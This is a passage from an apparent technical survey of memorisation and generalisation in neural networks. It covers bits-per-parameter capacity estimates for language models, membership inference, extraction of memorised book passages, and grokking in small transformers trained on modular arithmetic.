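According to the survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), the score changes steeply, at a rate of about 1/σ², in directions that lead off the surface, and much more gently along it. To copy, a network must also make the score steep along the surface around each training example. Citing 2024 work by Achilli and colleagues, the survey reports that this can happen in stages, with samples losing some of the surface's dimensions before they collapse onto single points. A face generator at such a stage might, for example, still vary the lighting but always return to the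 features of someone in its training set. Pixel distance could miss this kind of copying, because a change of lighting alters nearly every pixel.

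## Language models: capacity measured in bits per parameter

It is easier to measure how much a network stores when it models text than when it models images. A language model gives every possible string a probability q, and a compression program that uses the model's predictions can write the string in about −log₂ q bits, called its code length. A string with probability 1/8, for example, has a code length of 3 bits. If training on a text shortens its code length, the model has stored information about that text, and the number of bits saved measures how much.

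*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates a model's capacity from code lengths, which first requires deciding which of the saved bits count as memorised.

### Why an output does not prove memorisation

A model that answers the question "What is 2^100?" with 1267650600228229401496703205376 may have stored these 31 digits from a web page, or it may be able to do the multiplication. Both kinds of model give the same output and save about 100 of the 103 bits needed to encode 31 random digits, but only the first has memorised the answer from its training set.

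Morris and colleagues separate the two cases with a reference model, which stands in for general knowledge of the language and the world. The unintended memorisation of a text x is

code length of x under the reference model − code length of x under the trained model

or zero if the difference is negative. The remaining savings count as generalisation, meaning information about the process that produces the data. If the reference model can multiply, the 31 digits have a short code under both models, and the difference is close to zero. A random 31-digit serial number from the training set still costs the reference model 103 bits. A model that has stored the number needs almost none, so nearly all of the 103 bits count as unintended memorisation.

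The result depends on the reference model. If that model cannot multiply, the measure wrongly counts arithmetic as memorisation. If it trained on the same text as the model under test, the measure misses memorisation, especially of famous passages, which any large model has probably stored.

### Filling a model with random strings

Random strings remove the need for a reference model because they have no pattern to generalise from. Morris and colleagues drew each token at random from 2,048 possibilities, so each token carries 11 bits and a 64-token string carries 704. No model can encode unseen strings of this kind in fewer than 704 bits on average, so if a model encodes its training strings in fewer, the difference is memorisation.

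Researchers trained GPT-style transformers on larger and larger sets of strings and added up the bits each model saved in encoding them. At first, the total grew with the dataset because the model stored everything. It then levelled off at a value proportional to the number of parameters p. The average capacity was 3.5 bits per parameter for models trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.8 bits for models trained with 32-bit numbers. Doubling the precision added less than a tenth to the capacity, and even the 16-bit models stored less than a quarter of what the counting bound allows.

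At 3.5 bits per parameter, a model with one million parameters can store 3.5 million bits, or about 5,000 strings of 704 bits each. If it is trained on 1,000 strings, it can store all of them. If it is trained on 20,000, it still stores about 3.5 million bits in total, an average of 175 bits per string.

A plateau like this could also arise because, as Basareh and colleagues point out, a fixed batch size and number of steps give each string less training in a larger set. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026), which applies the random-string test to small sets of extra weights attached to existing language models, shows how much a short training run can distort the measurement. With the largest dataset, the test found no memorisation in several of the models, although training had clearly changed them. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the code length of unseen random strings fell from 1,068 to about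 840 bits because the model, which had started out expecting ordinary text, was learning that all tokens are equally likely. But no training string's code length fell below 704 bits within 16,000 steps, so the test counted no memorisation.

The plateau that Morris and colleagues found did not collapse in this way, which suggests that their models were close to a real limit. Longer training might still raise the plateau somewhat.

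### Ordinary text and the data-to-capacity ratio

For ordinary text, Morris and colleagues again needed a reference model, and they used one trained on far more text than the models under test. Unintended memorisation grew with the training set until the data filled the model's capacity, then declined. Loss on unseen text rose as the data approached capacity and fell beyond it. This is double descent with the number of examples n varying instead of p.

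The deciding quantity is the data-to-capacity ratio, the number of bits in the dataset divided by the number of bits the model can store. On a phase diagram, the boundary is where this ratio equals 1:

n = c × p / h

Here c is the capacity in bits per parameter and h is the number of bits in each example. For random strings, h is 704, so with c = 3.6 a model with 10 million parameters is full at about 51,000 strings. For ordinary text, h is smaller because the model can predict much of each passage, so the boundary moves to larger n. The boundary is a straight line through the origin, as in the solvable diffusion models.

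Morris and colleagues suggest that once a model cannot store its examples individually, it saves space by learning what they have in common. In 2025 they called this turning point "grokking", a term for networks that start to generalise long after they have fitted their training data. The published version, *How much can language models memorize?*, keeps the estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter and still describes the turning point, but drops the term.

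Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, dispute the idea that models generalise only once their capacity is full. They trained small transformers on an artificial language with 60 tokens in six categories of ten. Every sentence has six tokens, one from each category, and the categories can come in two orders. A model that treats all 60 tokens as equally likely needs 6 × log₂ 60 = 35.4 bits to encode a sentence. A model that has learned the grammar perfectly needs 1 + 6 × log₂ 10 = 20.9 bits, with one bit for the order. Saving more than 14.5 bits on a training sentence therefore requires memorising it.

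Early in training, the code lengths of training sentences and unseen sentences fell together towards 20.9 bits in all three network sizes. The smallest network stayed there. The two larger ones later fell below 20.9 bits on training sentences and got worse on unseen ones, especially the largest. So these networks learned the grammar long before they reached capacity, and the larger ones then memorised training sentences.

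The two findings can both be true because they concern different axes of the phase diagram. Morris and colleagues compare models that have finished training on datasets of different sizes, while Wang and colleagues follow a single model through training. Wang and colleagues found the same order as in diffusion models, where good samples come before copies. This order weakens the explanation that a model generalises because it lacks space. Lack of space may instead determine whether the model later memorises.

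### Detecting which texts were in the training set

A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a given text was in a model's training set. A simple version classifies the text as a member if the model's loss on it is low. This becomes harder as the dataset grows, because the model can store fewer bits about each text, while the loss varies by many bits between texts for reasons unrelated to membership, such as how predictable they are.

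Morris and colleagues fitted a formula for the attack's F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect attack and 0.5 for guessing:

F1 ≈ ½ × (1 + 1.34 × S(−0.034 × (r − 33.14))), with S(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the amount of data divided by the model's capacity. The formula only makes sense with the ratio this way round, because the score then approaches 1 for very small datasets and 0.5 for very large ones. The formula gives 0.95 at r = 12, 0.75 at r = 48 and 0.55 at r = 107, so the score falls gradually as r grows.

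The formula was tested on models with 1.5 billion parameters, much larger than those used to fit it. Dataset sizes were chosen so that the predicted scores ranged from near-guessing to near-certainty. The measured scores were close to the predictions at both ends and furthest off in the middle, where the curve is steep. This tested the formula beyond the data used to fit it, but only for one larger model size and one kind of attack.

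### Two thousandths of a bit per token

Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token. That is about one bit for a 500-token page and 190 bits for a 100,000-token novel. The data-to-capacity ratio is so large that the formula gives an F1 score of 0.5, no better than guessing.

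We can infer little about any particular text from these averages, because a model need not spread its capacity evenly. Suppose that storing a passage takes 3 bits per token beyond what the model can predict anyway. Then 29 billion bits would hold about 9.6 billion tokens, which is only one token in 1,600 of the training set but equals 96,000 novels of that length.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) looked for memorised passages from 200 books in 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several of the models had trained on. Starting at every tenth character of each book, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if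 this probability was at least 0.1%.

That threshold corresponds to a code length of only 10 bits for 50 tokens. If a model gave each correct token a probability of 90%, the probability of the whole passage would be 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues checked the threshold on books published after the models had been trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage in them had a probability above 10⁻¹⁵, or a code length below about 50 bits. The test therefore rarely classifies good prediction as memorisation.

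On average, the largest Llama 3.1 model in the study, with 70 billion parameters, had memorised about 0.6% of the passages in Books3. The share varied by book, from almost nothing to almost the whole text. The table shows, for two novels, the share of the text in passages that each model would reproduce with at least 1% and at least 50% probability.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, 1% | *Harry Potter*, 50% | *Sandman Slim*, 1% | *Sandman Slim*, 50% |
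|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1, 65 billion | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Cooper and colleagues then gave the Llama 3.1 model only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it continue from its own output. The model wrote out nearly all of the first Harry Potter book, using a search method that looks for the most probable continuation and chapter headings that their program inserted. The result scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. This was an extreme case, and most of the 200 books showed almost no memorisation in any model.

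The model had far more capacity than this required. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its 70 billion parameters can store 252 billion bits. A 100,000-token novel at 3 bits per token takes up 300,000 bits, about a millionth of that. Even storing 1,200 complete novels, or 0.6% of Books3, would use less than 0.2% of the model's capacity.

Repetition in the training data explains part of the difference between books. Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, still reproduced passages from a Books3 title where the book quotes the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, both of which appear all over the internet. *Memory Dial* (2026) reports, from experiments on six model designs, that frequent sequences are easier to memorise than rare ones. This fits the eigenvalue argument from diffusion models, which implies that a network learns repeated images sooner.

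How much of a book a model memorises depends on more than the book's popularity. Llama 3.1 reproduced about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size from other companies reproduced 4% and 6%. Newer Llama models also memorised more of the same books than older ones of the same size. Training choices evidently matter, but the companies do not publish enough detail to show which ones. These figures are lower bounds, because a longer prompt can bring out more. Llama 3.1 reproduced about 12.5% of *Beloved* with 50 tokens of context and nearly 80% with 800.

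### Is it two bits or more?

Other researchers have measured different capacities. According to Basareh and colleagues, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found about 2 bits per parameter when they trained several kinds of transformer on synthetic biographies. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) uses the same kind of test. A program draws each invented person's attributes at random, and these attributes carry 47.6 bits, not counting the name. After training, the researchers measure the model's remaining loss on the attributes. If the loss for one person is 10 nats, or 14.4 bits, the model has stored 47.6 − 14.4 = 33.2 bits about that person. The researchers add up the stored bits for all the people and divide by the number of parameters, p, to get the bits per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a million parameters could hold the attributes of about 42,000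 people.

Allen-Zhu and Li's figure depends on how often each fact is repeated in training. They found 2 bits per parameter with 1,000 repetitions of each fact, but only 1 with 100 repetitions. Most facts in real training data appear far less often than that, so large commercial models probably store fewer bits per parameter.

Capacity also depends on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapts the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels. Over 96 training runs with models of six widths, capacity again grew linearly with p, but at only about 0.8 bits per parameter. The LoRA experiments gave a lower bound of 2.0 bits for the largest model tested. Capacity grows linearly with p in all of these studies, but the slope varies almost fivefold with the kind of data and the way of counting.

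Basareh and colleagues challenge the straight line itself. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts such as (Paris, capital of, France), in which each of n entities is the subject of three facts and the answer is one of the same n entities. For each dataset, they looked for the narrowest network that could recall every fact perfectly. They tuned several training settings automatically and allowed up to 40,000 passes through the data, forty times the number of repetitions at which Allen-Zhu and Li got their 2 bits. For between 45 and 49,920 facts, written N, the necessary width was

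width ≈ 2.76 × ln(N + 81) − 10.1

Increasing the number of facts 32-fold, from 1,560 to 49,920, raised the width only from 10.3 to 19. The fit ruled out a power law, but only because of the largest datasets. Data from up to 6,240 facts were not enough to rule it out. Tuning only the learning rate and batch size made the width grow much faster, roughly as the number of facts to the power 0.75. Basareh and colleagues conclude that large language models may be able to store much more knowledge than earlier estimates suggest.

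### Where the facts are stored

In these networks, most of the weights are in the embedding table, which holds one list of numbers for every entity and relation. It grows with the data, and the formula for the width leaves it out. Basareh and colleagues also count the table separately, with these results:

| Facts (N) | Width | Share of weights outside the table | Bits per weight outside the table | Bits per weight in total |
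|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 75% | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 1,560 | 10.3 | 21% | 9.8 | 2.06 |
| 12,480 | 16.0 | 5% | 45.3 | 2.15 |
| 49,920 | 19.0 | 1% | 151.6 | 2.18 |

The largest dataset has 49,920 facts of 14 bits each, or about 700,000 bits. The 4,617 weights outside the table could hold at most about 148,000 bits at 32 bits each, so by the counting bound most of the facts must be in the table. Across all the weights, capacity levels off at about 2.2 bits per parameter, close to the figure from the biographies.

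A constant number of bits per weight predicts that the network's width grows with the logarithm of N. Each entity has one row in the table and is the subject of three facts, which carry 3 × log₂ n bits. If a weight stores c bits, the row needs 3 × log₂ n / c weights, and the row's length is the network's width. For n = 16,640 and c = 2.2 this gives a width of 19.1, and the measured width was 19. The total number of weights therefore grows slightly faster than N.

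A second experiment supports this reading. Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 but went from 9,216 entities with one relation to 96 entities with 96 relations, which made the table's vocabulary 48 times smaller. The necessary width rose from 6 to about 45. Counting all the weights, the first network stored 2.2 bits per parameter and the last stored 1.8. When the table had little room, the rest of the network stored the facts almost as efficiently.

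The results therefore show that small networks need careful tuning and long training to reach about two bits per parameter, not that transformers can store more than that. They also leave open how the width grows when the vocabulary stays fixed, as it does in real language models. These models split a rare name into several tokens, so the name has no table row of its own in which to store facts about it.

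These results don't contradict Kajitsuka and Sato's theorem that about √n weights are enough to memorise n examples, but there is no sign that training finds such solutions. In the experiments, trained networks had a capacity of between one and four bits per parameter, whatever the numerical precision of the weights.

### Facts in models people use

Researchers can count bits exactly with synthetic facts, but these counts are weak evidence of how much real knowledge a model holds. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models on 1,400 questions about real facts, grouped into seven levels of obscurity. Examples include the year a bridge was built or a journal was founded, and the research area of a little-known computer scientist. A model cannot work out such answers by reasoning, so it needs to have stored them.

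Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose linearly with the logarithm of p, so each tenfold increase in size produced the same gain in accuracy. This is consistent with a capacity proportional to p, because a model with ten times the capacity can store ten times as many facts, but most of the extra ones are too obscure to come up often in a test that covers both common and obscure facts.

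In mixture-of-experts models, only part of the network processes each token. Total parameter count predicted these models' recall better (R² = 0.67) than the number of parameters active at one time (R² = 0.41), as one would expect if facts are spread over all the weights.

Li also asked whether newer models store more facts for their size. On many reasoning tests, small recent models match much larger ones from a few years earlier. But factual recall at a fixed model size improved by only 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and about a tenth of what progress on other skills would predict. Basareh and colleagues suggest that better training could greatly increase facts per parameter, but this increase has not yet appeared in the models that companies release.

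Li dropped any question that a larger benchmark model got wrong and a smaller one got right, on the grounds that such questions are ambiguous. This filter removes some of the evidence against the main result, a steady rise with model size. The rise is too large and covers too many models to be an artefact, but the filter may account for some of its smoothness. The method also gives only rough estimates of undisclosed model sizes, with an error of up to a factor of three in either direction.

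### More parameters or more training

The experiments on facts and strings mostly measure how much a model can hold after long training. *When Graph Language Models Go Beyond Memorization* (Yamada and Sugiyama, 2026) shows what happens when a large model gets less training than a small one. Yamada and Sugiyama trained transformers on 3.4 million molecules to write molecules as strings of tokens, then counted how many of 1,024 generated molecules exactly matched one in the training set. They used two ways of writing a molecule, either as a list of its bonds or as a list of the steps for building it.

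| Encoding | Parameters (millions) | Passes through the data | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds | 10.5 | 50 | 12.6% |
| Bonds | 99.1 | 50 | 25.8% |
| Bonds | 132.2 | 50 | 31.7% |
| Bonds | 451.0 | 12 | 19.8% |
| Steps | 4.2 | 20 | 0.7% |
| Steps | 85.1 | 20 | 6.0% |
| Steps | 113.4 | 20 | 8.5% |
| Steps | 419.7 | 12 | 11.5% |

With the bond encoding, the largest network copied less than a network with under a third as many parameters. The larger network had trained on only 9 tokens per parameter, and the smaller on 128. Yamada and Sugiyama conclude that the number of training updates, not the number of parameters, limited copying.

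That conclusion is too strong given the rest of the table. Among networks that trained equally long, copying rose with size in both encodings. With the step encoding, it kept rising in the largest network despite the shorter training. The networks' training curves also show that copying increased only mildly with more steps, and that larger networks copied more after the same number of steps. Size and training time both matter, but their effects can't be separated for the largest networks, which differ from the others in both. Each network was trained only once.

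The number of molecules in the training set had a much larger effect. The same 132-million-parameter design produced 83% to 100% copies when trained on collections of 188 to 4,110 graphs, and 31.7% when trained on the set of 3.4 million.

Even this figure may overstate memorisation. A model that has learned the rules of chemistry will sometimes generate a real molecule without having stored it, especially a small and common one, just as a model can produce the 31 digits of 2^100 without having stored them. About 375,000 molecules in the collection were not in the training set. If the model generated these nearly as often as it generated an equal number of training molecules, most of its apparent copies would come from generalisation.

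## Small transformers that learn an exact rule

It is hard to tell whether a model has stored a molecule or worked it out from the rules of chemistry. It is much easier with modular arithmetic. Adding modulo 97 means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 97, so 60 + 50 gives 13. Division modulo a prime reverses multiplication, so 3/5 modulo 7 is 2 because 5 × 2 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7.

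The full table of such sums is finite, and every entry has one right answer. Researchers train a network on some entries and test it on the others. A network that has only stored its training answers can do little better than guess on the others, so its accuracy there measures generalisation without any copy test or reference model. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) gives this clean measurement as the reason for using such tasks.

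Because a + b = b + a, a network that ignores the order of its inputs can answer 5 + 3 after storing 3 + 5, without learning to add. If a random half of the addition table is in the training set, about half of the remaining entries appear there with their inputs swapped. This doesn't work for division, because a / b and b / a generally differ.

### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. Each number was a separate token with no stated size or order, so the network had to find the structure from the equations alone. It got almost every training answer right within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half stayed near chance until about step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only after close to a million. They named this delayed generalisation grokking.

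The delay before a network generalises depends strongly on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues trained networks on 25% to 30% of a table showing the result of combining any two rearrangements of five objects, and each percentage point they removed lengthened the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose almost together. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), Manir and Rupa train on only 20% of the sums modulo 97 because networks trained on larger shares generalise without the delay.

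Diffusion models follow the opposite order, producing good samples first and copies later. This is probably because only copying minimises the diffusion loss exactly, while in modular arithmetic a stored list of answers and the true rule both fit the training set perfectly. The loss on the training answers therefore does not determine which of the two a long run ends with.

### How much data the rule needs

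Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, explain why a network needs a minimum amount of training data to generalise. Their simplest network represents each number by an embedding (a list of trainable values), adds the two embeddings and passes the total to a decoder that outputs the answer. Suppose the training set contains 6 + 8 and 5 + 9. Both equal 14, so if the decoder gives different answers for different totals, the embeddings of 6 and 8 must add up to the same total as those of 5 and 9. With enough such equations, the embeddings must be evenly spaced along a line, and the network then also gets the unseen sums right. Liu and colleagues calculated that this happens once the training set holds about 40% of the 55 different pairs of digits, and the results from their trained networks matched the calculation.

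They also drew charts, with the decoder's learning rate and weight decay as the axes, and sorted each run into one of four phases:

| Phase | Over 90% right on training set within 100,000 steps | Over 90% right on unseen entries within 100,000 steps | Delay between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorisation | Yes | No | – |
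| Confusion | No | No | – |

Grokking occurred at training settings between those that led to comprehension and those that led to memorisation, and better-chosen settings removed it. The delay before the network generalises therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the task.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that weight decay favours whichever solution gives confident answers with the smallest weights. The rule needs the same weights however many examples there are, while a stored list of examples needs larger weights with every example added. At some critical dataset size the two need equally large weights, and above it the rule needs smaller ones. The network learns the stored list first because it is quicker to learn, then slowly replaces it with the rule.

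Varma and colleagues trained networks on random labels to measure how large the weights must be to memorise data. To give equally confident answers, these networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, while networks that had learned the rule did not. The theory also predicted that a network could lose a rule it had learned. To test this, they took networks that had learned addition modulo 113 from the full table and continued training them on a subset. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the removed entries fell to almost nothing, an effect they call ungrokking. The threshold was the same for every strength of weight decay they tried. Near this threshold, they also found runs that generalised only partly, although only about six of 200 clearly ended that way.

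This explanation relies on weight decay, but the run that Power and colleagues used as their main example had none. Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete and suspect that gradient descent itself is biased towards the rule in a similar but weaker way.

### A chart of network size against data

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, put the number of parameters p and the number of training examples n on the axes. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 and drew two lines. The memorisation capacity, measured with random labels, rises with p. The critical dataset size falls with p: a network of width 64 generalised almost perfectly from 3,000 examples, while one of width 32 needed 4,000. The lines cross and divide the chart into four zones:

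- Above the capacity line, the network cannot store all its examples. It memorises some, then learns the rule at least partly because that is the only way to lower its loss further.
- Below both lines, it stores everything and never learns the rule.
- Above the critical size but within capacity, it stores everything first and learns the rule later, which is grokking.
- Close to the critical size, it ends with a mixture of the two.

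The chart predicts double descent when n is below the crossing, because as the network grows, it passes from the first zone into pure memorisation and out again. With 2,600 examples, accuracy on unseen sums rose with width, fell to zero for widths between 24 and 40, and then rose again. With 4,000 or more examples, it rose steadily with width.

Larger transformers need less data to learn the rule, whereas larger networks in the image experiments needed more data before they stopped copying. Extra parameters bring a diffusion model closer to the minimum of its training loss, where it copies the training data. In arithmetic, extra parameters let the network either memorise the examples or learn the rule, and weight decay can then favour the solution with smaller weights.

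Networks lose much of this advantage when they have extra material to memorise. When Huang and colleagues mixed 3,000 sums with at least as many randomly labelled subtractions, the network had to be about 1,570 times larger to learn addition. They suggest that language models may gain some abilities only at large sizes for the same reason, because they must store facts while they learn general skills.

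### Measuring the two times separately

Huang and colleagues' chart suggests that a network should start to grok once it is large enough to store its training set. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye tested this with two-layer transformers that learned division modulo a prime q from half of the table. They used ten primes from 97 to 139, varied only the width W, which gives p = 32W² + (2q + 9)W parameters, and ran ten random seeds per size. They measured three things, all in epochs:

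- The memorisation time is how long a network takes to get 99% right on a training set of random labels with the same number of bits as the real one.
- The generalisation time is how long it takes to get 99% right on unseen divisions.
- The delay is the time between reaching 99% on the training divisions and 98% on the unseen ones. A size counts as grokking only if all ten runs have a delay.

For q = 113 there are 113 × 112 = 12,656 divisions, and the training set is half of them, or 6,328. Each answer is one of 115 tokens (the numbers and two symbols) and so takes 6.85 bits to specify, which means the training answers contain about 43,300 bits. At the 0.785 bits per parameter that Song and Ye measured for these networks, storing the training set should take about 55,000 parameters, which corresponds to a width of 38.

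Networks slightly smaller than this already got nearly all training and unseen divisions right, since the rule takes less space than the answers. Networks somewhat larger than this could store all the answers but still generalised at once. At width 62, or about 138,000 parameters, all ten runs had a delay before generalising. Song and Ye find three regimes as the prime p grows: networks too small to learn either way, networks that generalise immediately, and networks that memorise first.

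They explain the middle regime by speed. The memorisation time depends mainly on the capacity fraction f, their name for the data-to-capacity ratio. Their fitted laws are

memorisation time ≈ 2.94 × e^(15.5 f)

generalisation time ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸ × q^(−0.452) × p^(−1.11)

For q = 113 these give:

| Width | Parameters | f | Memorisation time (epochs) | Generalisation time (epochs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
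| 38 | 55,000 | 1.00 | about 15 million | 520 |
| 64 | 146,000 | 0.38 | 1,000 | 180 |
| 83 | 240,000 | 0.23 | 100 | 100 |

The 15 million is an extrapolation, because no network memorised random labels that filled much more than half its capacity within the 5,000-epoch limit. But the table shows why having just enough capacity makes no difference. Such a network takes so long to memorise the answers that it learns the rule first.

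Song and Ye suggest that the exponential comes from interference. If each stored example blocks c of the p directions in which the weights can move, an update that avoids the directions blocked by n examples keeps about (1 − c/p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nc/p) of its squared length. Setting c to q + 1 gives exponents between 11.6 and 15.4, close to the measured ones. They chose this value after seeing the data, and nobody has measured c in a transformer.

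### Delay begins before the times cross

Across the ten primes, the size at which the two times crossed had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which delay began, and predicted it better than the capacity threshold did. Both sizes increase with q, however, so a high correlation is easy to get. The comparison is also not fully independent, because the delay and the generalisation time come from the same runs.

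The predicted crossing was consistently too high, and delayed generalisation typically began at a network 32% smaller. At width 64, the laws predicted memorisation at about 1,000 epochs and generalisation at 180, yet every run fitted its training divisions before it learned the unseen ones. Networks evidently fit the real training answers much faster than random ones, perhaps because a partly learned rule already helps. The random sets also have different inputs, with four arbitrary tokens instead of two numbers and two fixed symbols. Random labels therefore measure how fast a network can store unrelated facts, which is only a stand-in for how fast it stores these answers.

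Song and Ye measured training accuracy while dropout was switching off random parts of the network. When they measured it without dropout, the memorisation time was two to fourteen times shorter, with the largest change in narrow networks. Some runs that seem to generalise without delay may therefore have fitted their training set earlier. The delays are also small compared with the one that made grokking famous, and the shortest at width 62 was two epochs.

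The size of the offset changes with the task, so a prediction for a new task needs its own calibration. For addition, delay began about 59% below the crossing. Tests with deeper networks were inconclusive because both the crossing and the onset of delay could be located in only 2 of 25 cases.

### A prime beyond which no size groks

Setting the two laws equal, with x = 15.5 f, gives

x − 1.11 ln x = R(q)

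where R(q) collects the terms that depend on q. The left side is never below 0.99, its value at x = 1.11. R(q) falls as q grows, from 2.14 at q = 113 to 0.99 at q ≈ 168. For larger primes the equation has no solution, so memorisation is never the faster process and no network size should grok consistently. The training set grows roughly as q², and a network large enough to store it quickly learns the rule even more quickly. The uncertainty range for the critical prime is 149 to 193.

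Song and Ye fitted the laws only up to q = 139, so larger primes were a test of them. At 193, 197 and 199, no model size they tried had a delay in all ten runs. There were five exceptions closer to the predicted limit, three at 173 and one each at 181 and 191. When they reduced the training share at q = 197 from 50% to 40%, 30% and 25%, consistent delay returned, starting at about 760,000, 214,000 and 107,000 parameters respectively. This is good evidence that the delay depends on the amount of data rather than the prime itself.

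*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reports a similar pattern for xʸ modulo m. As m rose from 97 to 1,997, the training settings that led to pure memorisation disappeared and those that led to immediate generalisation became more common. Grokking occurred mainly at intermediate values of m.

The prediction was less successful in detail. When Song and Ye measured the two times directly at six primes from 173 to 197, the average times still crossed at all of them, although the laws predicted they would not. The rule that all ten runs must have a delay is also strict. At one size for q = 197, only eight of the ten runs had a delay, which lasted one or two epochs. More seeds make the rule harder to meet, so the edge of the region depends partly on the number of runs.

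The laws also place the last crossing at 1.8 million parameters and f = 0.07, although Song and Ye fitted them only at f of 0.22 and above. The generalisation law is doubtful there. It implies that doubling the width W cuts the generalisation time about fourfold, but in one run at each of four widths from 64 to 512, the time fell only as W^(−0.12), or about 8% per doubling.

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) also found that width has a weak effect. Kataria trained 384 configurations of a simpler network without attention, with 100,000 to 960,000 parameters, on addition and division. Doubling the width shortened the time to generalise by a factor of 1.2, while doubling the share of the table used for training shortened it by a factor of four. The width result is based on three widths, and the fit leaves 27% of the variation unexplained.

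Kataria expects data to matter more than capacity in generative models as well, but the comparison depends on diffusion models memorising early and generalising later, and they generalise first. More data also makes the rule in modular arithmetic quicker to learn, but hardly changes how soon a diffusion model produces good samples.
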